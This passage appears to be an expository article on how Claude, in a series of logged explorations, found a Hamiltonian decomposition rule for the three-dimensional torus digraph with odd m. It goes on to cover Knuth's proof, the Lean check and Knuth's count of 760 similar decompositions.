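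Whether this can work depends on the rule used off the hyperplane, which Knuth does not report. In the simplest version, cycle 0 always bumps i, cycle 1 always bumps j and cycle 2 always bumps k, except on the hyperplane. That version fails at every size. Each move raises s by 1, so a cycle meets the hyperplane once every m moves. In the m−1 moves between, cycle 0 bumps i each time, which lowers i by 1 mod m. If it also bumped i at a vertex of the hyperplane, it would return to that vertex after only m moves. Cycle 0 must therefore bump j or k everywhere on the hyperplane. Likewise, cycle 1 cannot bump j there and cycle 2 cannot bump k, which leaves only the permutations 120 and 201.

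To avoid collisions, cycle 0 must make the same choice at all hyperplane vertices that share a value of i, for the same reason as on the diagonals of the square grid. Cycle 1 must make the same choice at all those that share a value of j. Both conditions can hold only if a single permutation applies to the whole hyperplane, and then cycle 0 closes after m² moves instead of m³.

Claude was close to an arrangement that works. For odd m, Park obtains a decomposition in which each cycle changes only its own coordinate except on two neighbouring layers, s = 0 and s = 1. In exploration 15, Claude turned from the single hyperplane to the full set of layers, which it called fibers.

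## Explorations 15 to 25: layers and computer search

The hyperplane Claude had been studying is one of m parallel hyperplanes, one for each value of s = (i+j+k) mod m. In exploration 15, Claude grouped the vertices by s, called each group a fiber, and described the digraph as "layered" because every move leads to the next fiber. Each of the m fibers has m² vertices, because i and j can each take m values and k must then be (s−i−j) mod m.

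Claude could therefore leave k out and use the pair (i, j) as a vertex's position in its fiber. For m = 3 the fibers look like this, with j running from 0 to 2 within each cell:

| | Fiber 0 | Fiber 1 | Fiber 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| i = 0 | 000, 012, 021 | 001, 010, 022 | 002, 011, 020 |
| i = 1 | 102, 111, 120 | 100, 112, 121 | 101, 110, 122 |
| i = 2 | 201, 210, 222 | 202, 211, 220 | 200, 212, 221 |

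Moves from fiber 2 lead back to fiber 0. Bumping i shifts the position one row down, (1, 0), bumping j shifts it one place to the right, (0, 1), and bumping k leaves it unchanged, (0, 0). From 111, at the centre of fiber 0, the three arcs lead into fiber 1, to 211 (just below the centre), 121 (just right of the centre) and 112 (the centre itself). The task was now to choose which cycle makes which of the three shifts at each position in each fiber.

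The fibers help mainly by splitting the local problem into independent parts. All three arcs into a vertex come from the fiber before it, so two arcs can collide only if they start in the same fiber. For m = 3, only 120 of the 6⁹ ways to fill in a fiber avoid collisions. Choosing one of these for each of the three fibers gives 120³ = 1,728,000 collision-free direction rules, out of 10²¹ in all. Of these 1,728,000 rules, 27,324 give decompositions, or about one in 63. A program that uses the fibers should therefore solve m = 3 easily.

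### Local search and backtracking

The simplest rule in this frame picks a permutation from s alone. Claude tried one, which turned out to be the formula g = i+j+k that had already failed. (No such rule can work, because every round of m moves then shifts all positions by the same amount, and m equal shifts lead back to the start.)

Next Claude used random local search, which starts from an arbitrary table, changes a little at a time and keeps the changes that help. According to Knuth, this solved m = 3 but showed no general pattern. With so many solutions, a random search ends at one near its starting point, and there is no reason to expect most of them to be regular.

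In exploration 18 Claude wrote the fiber framework as a program and ran an exhaustive backtracking search for m = 3. Exploration 2 also used backtracking, but this time the program was fast. It found a decomposition in 0.1 seconds, after examining 10,932 partly filled tables, or nodes.

The solution used the same permutation at all nine vertices of fiber 0. On its own, this is weak evidence about the general rule, because the search order may have produced it. Suppose the program began with fiber 0 and always tried 012 first. It would put 012 at all nine vertices, which causes no collision, and would change them only after every way of filling the other two fibers had failed. Renumbering the cycles turns any decomposition with a uniform fiber 0 into one with 012 throughout that fiber. The first solution found in this order would therefore have a uniform fiber 0 if any solution does. Knuth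 does not give the order that Claude's program used.

### Simulated annealing at m = 4

Exhaustive search becomes slow as the grid grows. A poor choice in the first fiber may cause no collision and show up only when a route closes too early, after the program has filled most of the table. The program then has to try many ways of filling the later fibers before it returns to that choice.

By exploration 20 Claude was using simulated annealing ("SA" in its log). This method starts with a complete table and a score for how far the table is from a solution, for instance the number of loops beyond the three that a decomposition has. At each step the program makes a small random change, which it keeps if the score improves and sometimes even if the score gets worse.

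How often the program accepts a worse score depends on a number called the temperature, T, which it gradually lowers. In the usual version, it accepts a change that makes the score worse by d with probability e^(−d/T). It accepts one extra loop about 37% of the time when T is 1, but less than 1% of the time when T is 0.2. Early in the run, the search can therefore leave a table that no single change improves, where plain local search would get stuck. Later, it rarely accepts a worse score. Knuth does not report the score Claude used or how it lowered the temperature.

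The annealing found a solution for m = 4 that also had a uniform fiber. This is better evidence than the uniform fiber at m = 3, because annealing does not fill the table in a fixed order. The 16 equal entries are therefore unlikely to be a side effect of the method, unless Claude had built the uniform fiber into the search.

Later work supports the hint. Two other rules, like Park's rule for odd m, use 012 on all but two neighbouring fibers. Maximilian Reitbauer's *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph* contains one for odd m. The other is for even m, and OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 Pro proved it correct in *A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude’s Cycles* (2026).

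### A serpentine in the other fibers

Uniform fibers cannot do the whole job, since a table made only of them depends on s alone. Some fibers must treat different positions differently. In exploration 21 Claude took the two-dimensional serpentine from exploration 3 and wrote it as a function on positions:

Q(i, j) = (i, j+1) if i+j ≡ m−1 (mod m), and (i+1, j) otherwise.

Q′, the complement of Q, bumps i where Q bumps j, and vice versa. Within a fiber, one cycle can follow Q, another can follow Q′ and the third can bump k without collisions. Claude tried a uniform choice in fiber 0 and a version of the serpentine in every other fiber. Knuth reports that this looked promising if and only if m was odd.

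If the serpentine is exactly Q and its complement, a parity argument explains the restriction to odd m. Bumping i or j moves a cycle to the next diagonal (the next value of i+j, modulo m), and bumping k keeps it on the same diagonal. In each fiber, two of the three cycles advance to the next diagonal, so over a round of m moves the three cycles together advance 2m diagonals. To reach every diagonal, a cycle must advance per round by a number that shares no factor with m. When m is even, all three numbers must be odd, but three odd numbers cannot add up to 2m. The layout therefore fails for every even m, whichever cycle follows Q in which fiber.

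For odd m the three advances can be m−1, m−1 and 2, and the layout is more than promising. The following arrangement gives a decomposition for every odd m:

| Fiber | Cycle 0 | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bumps i | bumps j | bumps k |
| 1 | follows Q′ | bumps k | follows Q |
| 2 | bumps k | follows Q′ | follows Q |
| 3, 5, ..., m−2 | follows Q | follows Q′ | bumps k |
| 4, 6, ..., m−1 | follows Q′ | follows Q | bumps k |

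For m = 3 only the first three rows apply. To check that the construction works, we can follow one cycle for m rounds of m moves each. It returns to its starting diagonal, having met each diagonal exactly once in every fiber. Its moves out of fiber 0 have bumped i either m times or not at all, so they cause no net change modulo m. A fiber where it follows Q has bumped i on m−1 diagonals, which is −1 modulo m, and a fiber where it follows Q′ has bumped i once. Cycles 0 and 1 follow Q′ in one more fiber than Q, so i has gone up by 1. Cycle 2 follows Q in two fibers, so i has gone down by 2. Since neither 1 nor 2 shares a factor with an odd m, the cycle needs m such groups of m rounds to return to its starting vertex, for a total of m³ moves.

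For m = 3, cycle 0 in this arrangement begins

000 → 100 → 110 → 111 → 211 → 221 → 222 → 022 → 122 → 120

and returns to 000 after 27 moves.

So in exploration 21 Claude had reached a layout that contains a full answer for odd m, ten explorations before it found a different answer. Nothing in Knuth's account suggests that Claude noticed. Knuth does not list the arrangements Claude tested, but the counts fit his summary. At m = 3, 24 of the 216 ways to fill in the layout are decompositions, so even a crude test would have found some. At m = 4, none of the 1,296 ways works.

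Claude still had to decide which cycle should follow Q in which fiber. A few lines of counting would have been enough, but Claude went back to computer search.

### Annealing at larger sizes

The promising result in exploration 21 led Claude to run simulated annealing "at scale". Knuth says little about these runs except that they came to nothing. He gives results only for exploration 24, in which Claude reported solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8 but saw no way to generalize them.

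| m | Entries in the table | Moves needed to check all three cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 192 |
| 6 | 216 | 648 |
| 8 | 512 | 1,536 |

These solutions added nothing new, since Stappers had already solved all three sizes, but they show that Claude's searches could get past an obstacle specific to even m. Park proves that no search can reach a decomposition for even m if it starts from 012 at every vertex and only exchanges two cycles' arcs along whole alternating chains. Claude's program must have started from another table, allowed collisions along the way, or made other kinds of changes.

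Claude's tables were no closer to a formula than Stappers's had been. Finding a rule in a table requires knowing which of the table's features matter. Annealing makes this hard because a score that counts loops does not favour regular tables over messy ones. When two choices work equally well, the program picks one at random, so the finished table mixes accidental choices with necessary ones.

A pattern that appears in one table may also fail at other sizes. Of the 4,554 decompositions for m = 3, Knuth later found only 760 that still work at every odd size when extended in the same way as the cycle that closed after 75 steps at m = 5. A solution for m = 3 chosen at random would therefore have about a one in six chance of extending this way.

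The even sizes that Claude solved, m = 4, 6 and 8, were particularly poor guides to a general rule. The rule in *A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude's Cycles* starts at m = 8. Park's even construction starts at m = 6, uses a different version for m that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 6, and needs a separate table for m = 4. Neither general rule covers all three sizes, so a search for one pattern in Claude's solutions might have failed even if each solution had been as regular as possible.

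A search can help find a formula if it looks for rules of a particular form instead of complete tables. For example, a program could require the permutation in each fiber to depend on only one coordinate, and keep only the rules that work at m = 3, 5 and 7. This would discard accidental patterns, and the few remaining rules would be short enough to read. Knuth mentions no search of this kind among explorations 22 to 25.

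After exploration 25, Claude concluded that it needed mathematics instead of more annealing. This was fair given the larger runs, but Claude had not yet learned everything it could from the earlier ones, including the solution from exploration 20, which it later returned to.

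## Explorations 26 to 31: a near miss, then the rule

After giving up on annealing, Claude wrote, "Maybe the right framing is: don't think in fibers", and proposed to think directly about what makes a cycle Hamiltonian. Most of its earlier attempts had started from a table of permutations and tried to make each cycle a single loop. In exploration 27, Claude instead started with three routes that were certain to be single loops and checked whether any two shared an arc.

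### Three serpentines

The first route was the three-dimensional serpentine from exploration 4, which bumps i everywhere except on the hyperplane s = m−1. To get the other two, Claude rotated the coordinates, so that cycle 1 treats j, k and i exactly as cycle 0 treats i, j and k. If d₀(i, j, k) is the number of the coordinate that cycle 0 bumps at ijk, the log's formulas are

d₁(i, j, k) = (d₀(j, k, i) + 1) mod 3,  d₂(i, j, k) = (d₀(k, i, j) + 2) mod 3.

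Written out, the three routes are:

| | Off the hyperplane | On the hyperplane | Exception on the hyperplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle 0 | bumps i | bumps j | bumps k if i = 0 |
| Cycle 1 | bumps j | bumps k | bumps i if j = 0 |
| Cycle 2 | bumps k | bumps i | bumps j if k = 0 |

Claude tested every m from 3 to 9 and found all three routes Hamiltonian each time. The tests were almost certain to pass, because the serpentine is Hamiltonian at every size and renaming a route's coordinates does not change whether it forms a single loop.

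At every hyperplane vertex with a zero coordinate, two of the routes bump the same coordinate and so use the same arc. Claude called this a conflict. Each coordinate is 0 at m vertices of the hyperplane, which makes 3m, but three vertices have two zeros and are counted twice, which leaves the 3(m−1) conflicts that Claude counted. Everywhere else the three routes leave by different arcs. Off the hyperplane they bump i, j and k respectively, and at hyperplane vertices with no zero coordinate they bump j, k and i.

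For m = 3 there are six conflicts among the 27 vertices:

| Vertex | Cycle 0 | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Unused arc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 002 | k | i | i | j |
| 020 | k | k | j | i |
| 200 | j | i | j | k |
| 011 | k | k | i | j |
| 110 | j | k | j | i |
| 101 | j | i | i | k |

For m = 9, conflicts occur at 24 of the 729 vertices. The share therefore falls from 22% to about 3%, and it keeps falling as m grows.

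### Why a few conflicts are enough

At each conflict, two cycles share an arc and another arc goes unused, so even one conflict prevents the routes from forming a decomposition. Moving one of the two cycles to the unused arc does not fix this, because that arc leads to a different vertex, which the cycle already visits.

At 011, cycles 0 and 1 both bump k, and no cycle bumps j. If cycle 0 bumps j there instead, it arrives at 021, which it also enters from 020, so its choice at 020 has to change too. If it bumps j at 020, it arrives at 000, which it also enters from 002. If it bumps j at 002 as well, it arrives at 012, the one vertex that the first change had left it unable to reach. After these three changes, cycle 0 again enters every vertex exactly once. But it no longer bumps k anywhere, so its single loop of 27 vertices has split into three loops of nine, one for each value of k.

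The other options are worse. If cycle 1 takes the unused arc at 011, it bumps j in all three fibers and returns to 011 after three moves. If cycle 0 takes the unused arc at 020, it also returns to its starting point after three moves, because it already bumps i in the other two fibers.

For larger m, the chain of forced changes runs through all m hyperplane vertices with i = 0 and again leaves cycle 0 with no k-bumps. The number of conflicts therefore understates how far the three routes were from a decomposition. No decomposition can contain even one unaltered serpentine, for the same reason that exploration 5 could not succeed, and here all three cycles were serpentines.

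### What exploration 29 ruled out

Claude could not resolve the conflicts. According to Knuth, Claude then proved in exploration 29 that many plausible scenarios were impossible. He omits the proof but quotes the log's conclusion, which begins, "This kills the 'single-hyperplane + rotation' approach entirely."

The approach assumed that each cycle always bumps its own coordinate except on a single hyperplane, so any repair has to take place there. It also assumed that cycles 1 and 2 are rotated copies of cycle 0. The first assumption fails even without the second because, as explained under explorations 6 to 14, avoiding collisions requires the same permutation on the whole hyperplane, and cycle 0 then closes too early.

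The rotation formulas determine all three cycles' choices at 011 from cycle 0's choices at 011, 110 and 101. Three such vertices form a rotation orbit. In exploration 27, cycle 0 bumps coordinate 2 at 011 and coordinate 1 at the other two. The formulas add 0, 1 and 2 to these choices, in that order, which gives 2, 2 and 0 (mod 3), the conflict in the table. To avoid a conflict, cycle 0's three choices across an orbit must either be equal or be 0, 1 and 2 in cyclic order.

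Only equal values are possible on the hyperplane, because cycle 0 cannot bump i there. This fits Claude's conclusion, in the next sentence Knuth quotes from the log, that it had to allow "different values across a rotation orbit". Read literally, that would let Claude keep the rotation and change more fibers, but the rule it found two explorations later uses neither the rotation nor the single hyperplane.

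Park (2026), in *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 5-torus for odd modulus*, used the combination to solve the corresponding problem with five dials for every odd m. His five cycles are rotated copies of one another, and their choices vary from vertex to vertex on only one layer. But on two of the other layers, each cycle bumps a coordinate that is not its own. The argument above does not cover cycles of that kind for three dials, and it is unclear whether Claude's proof did.

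### One coordinate in each fiber

In exploration 30 Claude went back to fibers. It looked again at the solution that simulated annealing had found in exploration 20 and noticed that the permutation in each fiber depended on only one coordinate, which was j in fiber 0 and i in fibers 1 and 2.

This is a much stronger regularity than the uniform fiber Claude had noticed before. Suppose the permutations in a fiber depend only on i. If a cycle bumped i from one row of the fiber but not from the next, it would enter some vertices twice, because arcs from both rows would end in the second row. So a cycle must bump i either everywhere in the fiber or nowhere, and exactly one cycle bumps it everywhere. The other two bump j and k, and can swap which one each bumps at some values of i without a collision.

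Any table of this form is therefore free of collisions at every size, and it remains only to check whether each cycle is a single loop. The form also reduces the number of candidates. For m = 3, there are 3 × 2³ = 24 ways to fill a fiber whose permutations depend on one given coordinate. Using j for fiber 0 and i for the other two gives 24³ = 13,824 tables, compared with 1,728,000 collision-free tables in all.

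Claude had been close to this idea in exploration 21. The serpentine function Q depends on whether i+j is m−1, and since i+j+k is fixed within a fiber, this is the same as checking whether k has a particular value. So the layout from exploration 21 also used a single coordinate in each fiber, but it was always k. The annealed solution used j in one fiber and i in the others.

It is unclear which solution Claude reread. The only annealed solution that Knuth describes from exploration 20 is for m = 4, which has four fibers, yet he lists the pattern for only three. The m = 4 solution cannot have had the pattern in all four, because any table of this form can be reached from 012 everywhere by exchanging two cycles' arcs along whole alternating chains, and Park proved that such exchanges never produce a decomposition when m is even. Either the fourth fiber was irregular, or exploration 20 had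 also produced a solution for m = 3, whose only fibers are 0, 1 and 2. An m = 3 solution fits better with Knuth's statement that the pattern held at "each fiber", and with the next rule, which has exactly this pattern at m = 3.

The annealing could not produce a general construction, as Claude had noted after exploration 25, but it had produced a table regular enough to suggest one. Claude went through about ten more explorations before it looked at that table closely.

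### The rule

In exploration 31, Claude turned the observation into a Python program. To do this, it had to decide how to extend the three fibers of a small case to m fibers and which values of i and j to treat as special. Knuth does not report how Claude made these choices. In the resulting program, the first and last fibers each have their own instructions, all the fibers between them share one set, and each fiber has one special value.

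Knuth printed a simplified version of the program in the language C. Its rule is as follows, with s = (i+j+k) mod m:

| Fiber | Condition | Permutation | Cycle 0 bumps | Cycle 1 bumps | Cycle 2 bumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | j = m−1 | 012 | i | j | k |
| s = 0 | any other j | 210 | k | j | i |
| 0 < s < m−1 | i = m−1 | 201 | k | i | j |
| 0 < s < m−1 | any other i | 102 | j | i | k |
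| s = m−1 | i = 0 | 210 | k | j | i |
| s = m−1 | any other i | 120 | j | k | i |

In each fiber, one cycle bumps the same coordinate whether or not the condition holds. Cycle 1 always bumps j in fiber 0 and i in the middle fibers, and cycle 2 always bumps i in the last fiber. The other two cycles in each fiber swap the coordinates they bump at the special value.

To follow cycle 0, one computes s, finds the matching row and reads the first digit of the permutation. For m = 3, the special value m−1 is 2, and the route from 000 begins:

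| Vertex | s | Condition | Permutation | Cycle 0 bumps | Next vertex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | j is not 2 | 210 | k | 001 |
| 001 | 1 | i is not 2 | 102 | j | 011 |
| 011 | 2 | i = 0 | 210 | k | 012 |
| 012 | 0 | j is not 2 | 210 | k | 010 |

At 012 the coordinates add up to 3, so s is 0 again and the route is back in the first fiber. It continues through 020 to 021, where s is 0 and j is 2. There the permutation is 012, and cycle 0 bumps i for the first time, arriving at 121. By then it has visited all nine vertices with i = 0, counting 022 and 002, which come just before 000 at the end of the circuit.

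The same rows work for a larger grid without any new entries. When m = 5, there are three middle fibers instead of one, so cycle 0 bumps j three times in a row where it did so once before:

000 → 001 → 011 → 021 → 031 → 032

The cycles in this decomposition are not rotated copies of one another, as a count of their moves for m = 3 confirms:

| | Bumps of i | Bumps of j | Bumps of k |
|---|---|---|---|
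| Cycle 0 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Cycle 1 | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| Cycle 2 | 15 | 3 | 9 |

Rotation would give every row the same three numbers in a different order. Each column adds up to 27, as it must if the cycles use every arc once.

### The hour and the tests

Claude's program gave valid results for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, which were logged as a "perfect decomposition!" Knuth places this success at exploration 31, about one hour after the session began. That hour covers the whole search for the odd case and presumably includes the restarts, since Knuth counts from the start of the session.

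Knuth does not describe a later step in which Claude optimized the odd-case solution in seconds. The times under a minute in his note are for other work. In exploration 18, a search for a single solution at m = 3 took 0.1 seconds, and when Stappers returned to the problem in March, a solver found solutions for even sizes within seconds. Faisal, reporting on Knuth's December lecture, also writes that Claude found the solution in about an hour, on the thirty-first attempt.

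Stappers then ran the Python program himself for every odd m from 3 to 101 and found a perfect decomposition each time. The largest of these 50 sizes has more than a million vertices, and following all three cycles at every size takes about 40.6 million moves. This was a much harder test than Claude's own, which stopped at 1,331 vertices.

Stappers concluded that the problem was solved for odd m and told Knuth. Knuth thought the conclusion quite reasonable, but the tests did not establish it for m = 103 or any larger size, so he began looking for a proof.

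## Why the rule works: Knuth's proof and the 760 alternatives

Stappers's 50 successful tests did not prove the rule, because patterns in this area can hold for many cases and then break, as with Trotter and Erdős's two rings. Knuth found a closer example while studying Claude's rule. He used a fixed recipe to extend Hamiltonian cycles for m = 3 to larger grids. Of the 1,012 that were still Hamiltonian at m = 5, 16 failed at m = 7.

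Knuth's note contained a proof by 2 March, three days after he heard the news. Half of what he had to show is immediate, since a rule that assigns a permutation to every vertex uses each arc exactly once. He also had to show that each cycle is a single loop of m³ moves for every odd m.

### Cycle 0, block by block

In fiber 0, cycle 0 bumps i if j = m−1 and k otherwise. In the middle fibers, it bumps k if i = m−1 and j otherwise. In the last fiber, where s = m−1, it bumps k if i = 0 and j otherwise.

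The route returns to fiber 0 after every m moves, so it is enough to show that it visits all m² vertices of that fiber before repeating one. The route then closes after m² rounds of m moves, or m³ moves in total. It cannot repeat a vertex of another fiber before then, because it would follow the same path from that vertex both times and reach the same vertex of fiber 0 twice.

Knuth noticed that i changes only when s = 0 and j = m−1. For each value of i there is exactly one such vertex, i(m−1)(1−i), with 1−i reduced modulo m (140 when m = 5 and i = 1). The m² vertices with a given i therefore form a block with a single exit. A route that visits all of them must do so in one stretch, because it can use the exit only once. This reduces the proof to following the route through one block at a time.

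The block i = 0 is the delicate one. The route enters it from the exit of the block i = m−1, which is the vertex (m−1)(m−1)2, and so it arrives at 0(m−1)2. For m = 5 this is 042, and the route continues

042 → 002 → 012 → 022 → 023

to its first vertex with s = 0. The next round is

023 → 024 → 034 → 044 → 004 → 000.

In each round of this block, the route bumps k once, j three times and k once more, so k rises by 2 and j rises by 3, which is the same as falling by 2 modulo 5. At the vertices with s = 0, k therefore takes the values 3, 0, 2, 4 and 1, in that order. These are all five possible values, and each belongs to a different vertex of fiber 0, since i is 0 and j must be −k. When k reaches 1, j is 4, and the route leaves the block by bumping i.

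For general m, a round consists of one bump of k, m−2 bumps of j and another bump of k. The values of k at s = 0 start at 3 and go up in steps of 2, modulo m. When m is odd, steps of 2 reach every value before repeating any. The last value is 1, because one more step would lead back to 3. The route exits at k = 1, so it leaves only after passing through all m of the block's vertices with s = 0.

When m is even, steps of 2 from 3 reach only odd numbers. The route gets to the exit after m/2 rounds and has then seen half of the block. The other half is a loop of its own, which never reaches the exit. For m = 4 that loop is

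000 → 001 → 011 → 021 → 022 → 023 → 033 → 003 → 000,

and cycle 0 consists of this loop of 8 moves and another of 56.

The remaining blocks are easier, and they work for even m too. If i is neither 0 nor m−1, the route enters at i(m−1)(2−i). Cycle 0 bumps j in every fiber except fiber 0, where it bumps k. Each round raises k by 1 and j by m−1, which is the same as lowering j by 1. The first vertex with s = 0 has j = m−2. j then decreases to 0 and wraps to m−1, where the exit is, so the route passes through all m vertices of the block with s = 0. Bumping i there leads to (i+1)(m−1)(1−i), which is the entrance formula with i+1 in place of i.

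In the block i = m−1, cycle 0 bumps k everywhere except in the last fiber, where it bumps j. Each round therefore raises j by 1 and lowers k by 1. The cycle enters the block at (m−1)(m−1)3 and meets fiber 0 at (m−1)01, (m−1)10 and so on, up to (m−1)(m−1)2. From there it exits to 0(m−1)2, where the circuit began.

For m = 5, the 25 vertices of fiber 0 appear in this order:

| Block | Vertices with s = 0, in the order of the route |
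|---|---|
| i = 0 | 023, 000, 032, 014, 041 |
| i = 1 | 131, 122, 113, 104, 140 |
| i = 2 | 230, 221, 212, 203, 244 |
| i = 3 | 334, 320, 311, 302, 343 |
| i = 4 | 401, 410, 424, 433, 442 |

Each row ends at the vertex with j = 4, the exit.

### Cycles 1 and 2

Knuth covers the other two cycles more briefly in an appendix, where he lists the order in which each visits the vertices of fiber 0.

Cycle 1 bumps j in fiber 0 and i in all m−2 middle fibers. In the last fiber it bumps k, unless i is 0 at that point, in which case it bumps j. So i goes down by 2 in every round. If the route starts with i = 0, the values of i at s = 0 are 0, −2, −4 and so on down to 2, and for odd m these are again all the values modulo m. Each round adds 1 to j. The round that starts at i = 2 adds another 1, because i has dropped to 0 by the time the route gets to the last fiber. After m rounds i is back at 0 and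 j has gone up by m+1, or 1 modulo m. The route needs m such groups of m rounds to return to its starting point, so it passes through all m² vertices of the fiber. For m = 3 the order is

000, 111, 222, 012, 120, 201, 021, 102, 210.

The appendix misprints the condition for bumping i in this cycle as 0 < s < m+1; the upper limit should be m−1. Since s is at most m−1, the printed condition would include the last fiber, where cycle 2 already bumps i. Cycle 1 would then close after only m² moves. Claude's program and Knuth's list of vertices are correct, so the misprint does not affect the proof. Knuth fixed it in his revision of 16 March.

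Cycle 2 goes through fiber 0 one value of j at a time. It bumps i in fiber 0 (or k if j = m−1), k in the middle fibers (or j if i = m−1), and i in the last fiber. As long as j is not m−1, a round usually raises i by 2 and leaves j unchanged. Starting from i = 0, the cycle passes through all m values of i, ending with m−2. In the round that starts at i = m−2, the first move makes i equal to m−1, so the cycle bumps j in all the middle fibers. The round ends with i = 0 and j lower by 2, and the pattern repeats.

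When j is m−1, i goes up by 1 per round instead, from 0 to m−1, and then j drops by 2 as before. Because m is odd, dropping by 2 takes j through all its values too. So Cycle 2 relies on odd m twice, once for i and once for j.

### Return maps

All these arguments use only the vertices where the route meets fiber 0. Park organizes his own proof around this idea. The return map of a cycle sends each vertex of fiber 0 to the vertex of fiber 0 that the cycle reaches m moves later. His lemma states that a cycle is Hamiltonian exactly when its return map is a single cycle of length m². This holds because every move raises s by 1, so each loop of the full route meets the fiber once every m moves. A loop of the return map with L vertices therefore corresponds to a loop of the route with mL vertices.

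With positions written as (i, j), the return map of Claude's cycle 1 fits on one line:

(i, j) → (i−2, j+1), except that (2, j) → (0, j+2).

The description no longer includes the m−2 middle fibers, which removes most of the work of following the route. At m = 101, a question about 1,030,301 vertices becomes a question about a map on 10,201 positions, and the map's formula is the same at every size.

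Park compares such maps to an odometer. The first coordinate moves by the same amount d in every round. The second changes by an amount that depends only on the first, just as the tens digit of an odometer moves only when the units digit passes from 9 to 0. If d has no factor in common with m, the first coordinate takes each of its m values once in m rounds, and the second changes by a fixed total over those rounds. Park proves that, in that case, the return map is a single cycle if and only if this total also has no factor in common with m.

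For Claude's cycle 1, the clock is i, with d = −2, and the total is m + 1, which is 1 modulo m. When m is odd, the criterion proves in one line that the cycle is Hamiltonian. When m is even, i takes only half of its values, so the cycle cannot be Hamiltonian. Cycle 0 does not have this form because its steps change from block to block, so Knuth had to treat its blocks separately.

Park's later proof, which covers any odd m and any number of dials, uses the number 2 in the same way. He adds one dial at a time, and ensures that one circuit of each cycle's old route turns the new dial by a total of 1, 2, −1 or −2 modulo m. Because m is odd, none of these numbers shares a factor greater than 1 with it, so each cycle remains a single cycle when the new dial is added.

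### The computer-checked proof

Kim Morrison, from the Lean community, soon translated Knuth's proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Morrison's version was online by 4 March. Knuth heard about it from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, and wrote that he was glad of the check because he had "been getting more errorprone lately".

The misprint in the appendix is a small example of what such a check can catch. A human reader would probably work out what Knuth meant by "m+1" or miss the error, but Lean would reject a proof that relied on the printed condition, because that condition describes a cycle that is too short.

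A reader who trusts the checker still has to make sure that the theorem in the file is the intended one. Google DeepMind's collection *Formal Conjectures* includes a Lean statement of Knuth's theorem, which shows how little there is to inspect. It defines a Hamiltonian cycle as a permutation of the vertices that always moves along an arc, forms a single cycle and leaves no vertex in place. A decomposition is three such permutations, with every arc belonging to exactly one of them. The theorem is that a decomposition exists for every odd m greater than 1. (The same page lists the even case as open, which is out of date.)

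### Knuth's census

After proving one rule correct, Knuth asked how many others of the same kind there are. Claude's rule depends only on whether each of i, j and s is 0, m−1 or something in between. When m = 3, the only value in between is 1, so the entire rule can already be seen in the smallest case.

Knuth turned this into a recipe for extending any Hamiltonian cycle for m = 3 to a larger odd m. At each vertex of the large grid, the recipe replaces each of i, j and s by 0 if it is 0, by 2 if it is m−1, and by 1 otherwise. The new values determine one vertex of the small grid, and the extended route bumps the coordinate that the small cycle bumps at that vertex. For example, at the vertex 301 with m = 5, i = 3 becomes 1, j = 0 stays 0, and s = 4 becomes 2. These values give the small vertex 101, where Claude's cycle 0 bumps j, so the extended route goes from 301 to 311.

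A cycle is generalizable, in Knuth's terminology, if its extension is Hamiltonian for every odd m. He tried the recipe on all the Hamiltonian cycles for m = 3:

| For m = 3 | Number |
|---|---|
| Hamiltonian cycles | 11,502 |
| Those whose extension to m = 5 is Hamiltonian | 1,012 |
| Those whose extensions to m = 5 and m = 7 are both Hamiltonian | 996 |
| Those that extend to every odd m | 996 |
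| Decompositions | 4,554 |
| Decompositions in which all three cycles extend to every odd m | 760 |

For the last line, he repeated the exact cover search that had produced the 4,554 decompositions, but using only the 996 generalizable cycles.

Knuth did not print proofs for the 996, but he found that no cycle of this kind that passes at m = 3, 5 and 7 fails later. Claude had tested its program at those three sizes and at 9 and 11. Knuth's result makes the tests at 3, 5 and 7 conclusive on their own, but neither Claude nor Stappers had that result, so the tests were only encouraging at the time.

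Knuth calls a decomposition "Claude-like" if the rule for its permutations depends only on whether each of i, j and s is 0, m−1 or neither. According to his theorem, such a rule gives a decomposition for every odd m above 1 exactly when the three routes it produces at m = 3 are all generalizable.

If one of the three routes is not a Hamiltonian cycle at m = 3, or its extension fails at some odd m, the decomposition fails at that size. Conversely, if all three routes are generalizable, then at any odd m each one is a Hamiltonian cycle and leaves every vertex exactly once. The rule assigns a permutation to each vertex, so the three routes leave it by different arcs. Together they use every arc exactly once, as a decomposition requires.

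The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, but it makes the count possible. One can check each cycle without considering which others it will be combined with, and this reduces a question about infinitely many grids to a search through a finite list. It follows that exactly 760 Claude-like decompositions are valid for all odd m.

Generalizable cycles tend to occur together in the same decomposition. They make up less than 9% of all Hamiltonian cycles for m = 3. If each of a decomposition's three cycles were independently generalizable at that rate, only about three of the 4,554 decompositions would consist entirely of generalizable cycles.

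### How large the target was

Claude therefore needed to find only one of the 760 decompositions, which correspond to 4,560 direction rules because the cycles can be numbered in six ways. These rules are too rare to find by chance among all 10²¹ direction rules for m = 3, but they make up about one in 379 of the 1,728,000 that avoid collisions.

A program could have exploited this by picking collision-free tables for m = 3 at random, extending each one by Knuth's recipe, and following the three routes at m = 3, 5 and 7. That takes at most 1,485 moves per table, and a few hundred tables would probably be enough. Claude ran much larger searches between explorations 21 and 25. But such a program depends on two ideas, the fibers and the guess that only 0 and m−1 need special treatment, and Claude did not have both until exploration 31. Knuth also emphasizes the ideas when he writes that Claude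 found its solution "by deducing where to look".

The count of 760 also leaves out any rule for odd m that singles out other values, such as the layout from exploration 21, which alternates between odd and even fibers.

Knuth wondered whether Claude's decomposition was the nicest of the 760. He looked at several others, which behaved somewhat differently, and liked none of them better. He also looked for symmetry under rotation of the coordinates i, j and k. Rotating them in a decomposition for m = 3 always gives another one, but the new one may not extend to larger grids, because the recipe treats i and j specially but not k. Of the 760, 136 still extend to larger grids under one rotation, but none does so under each of the two rotations.

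### A simpler rule on the same list

A few days later Maximilian Reitbauer sent Knuth a rule that is simpler to compute. Outside two fibers, it uses the permutation 012 at every vertex:

| Fiber | Condition | Permutation |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | j = m−1 | 201 |
| s = 0 | any other j | 021 |
| 0 < s < m−1 | none | 012 |
| s = m−1 | j = 0 | 102 |
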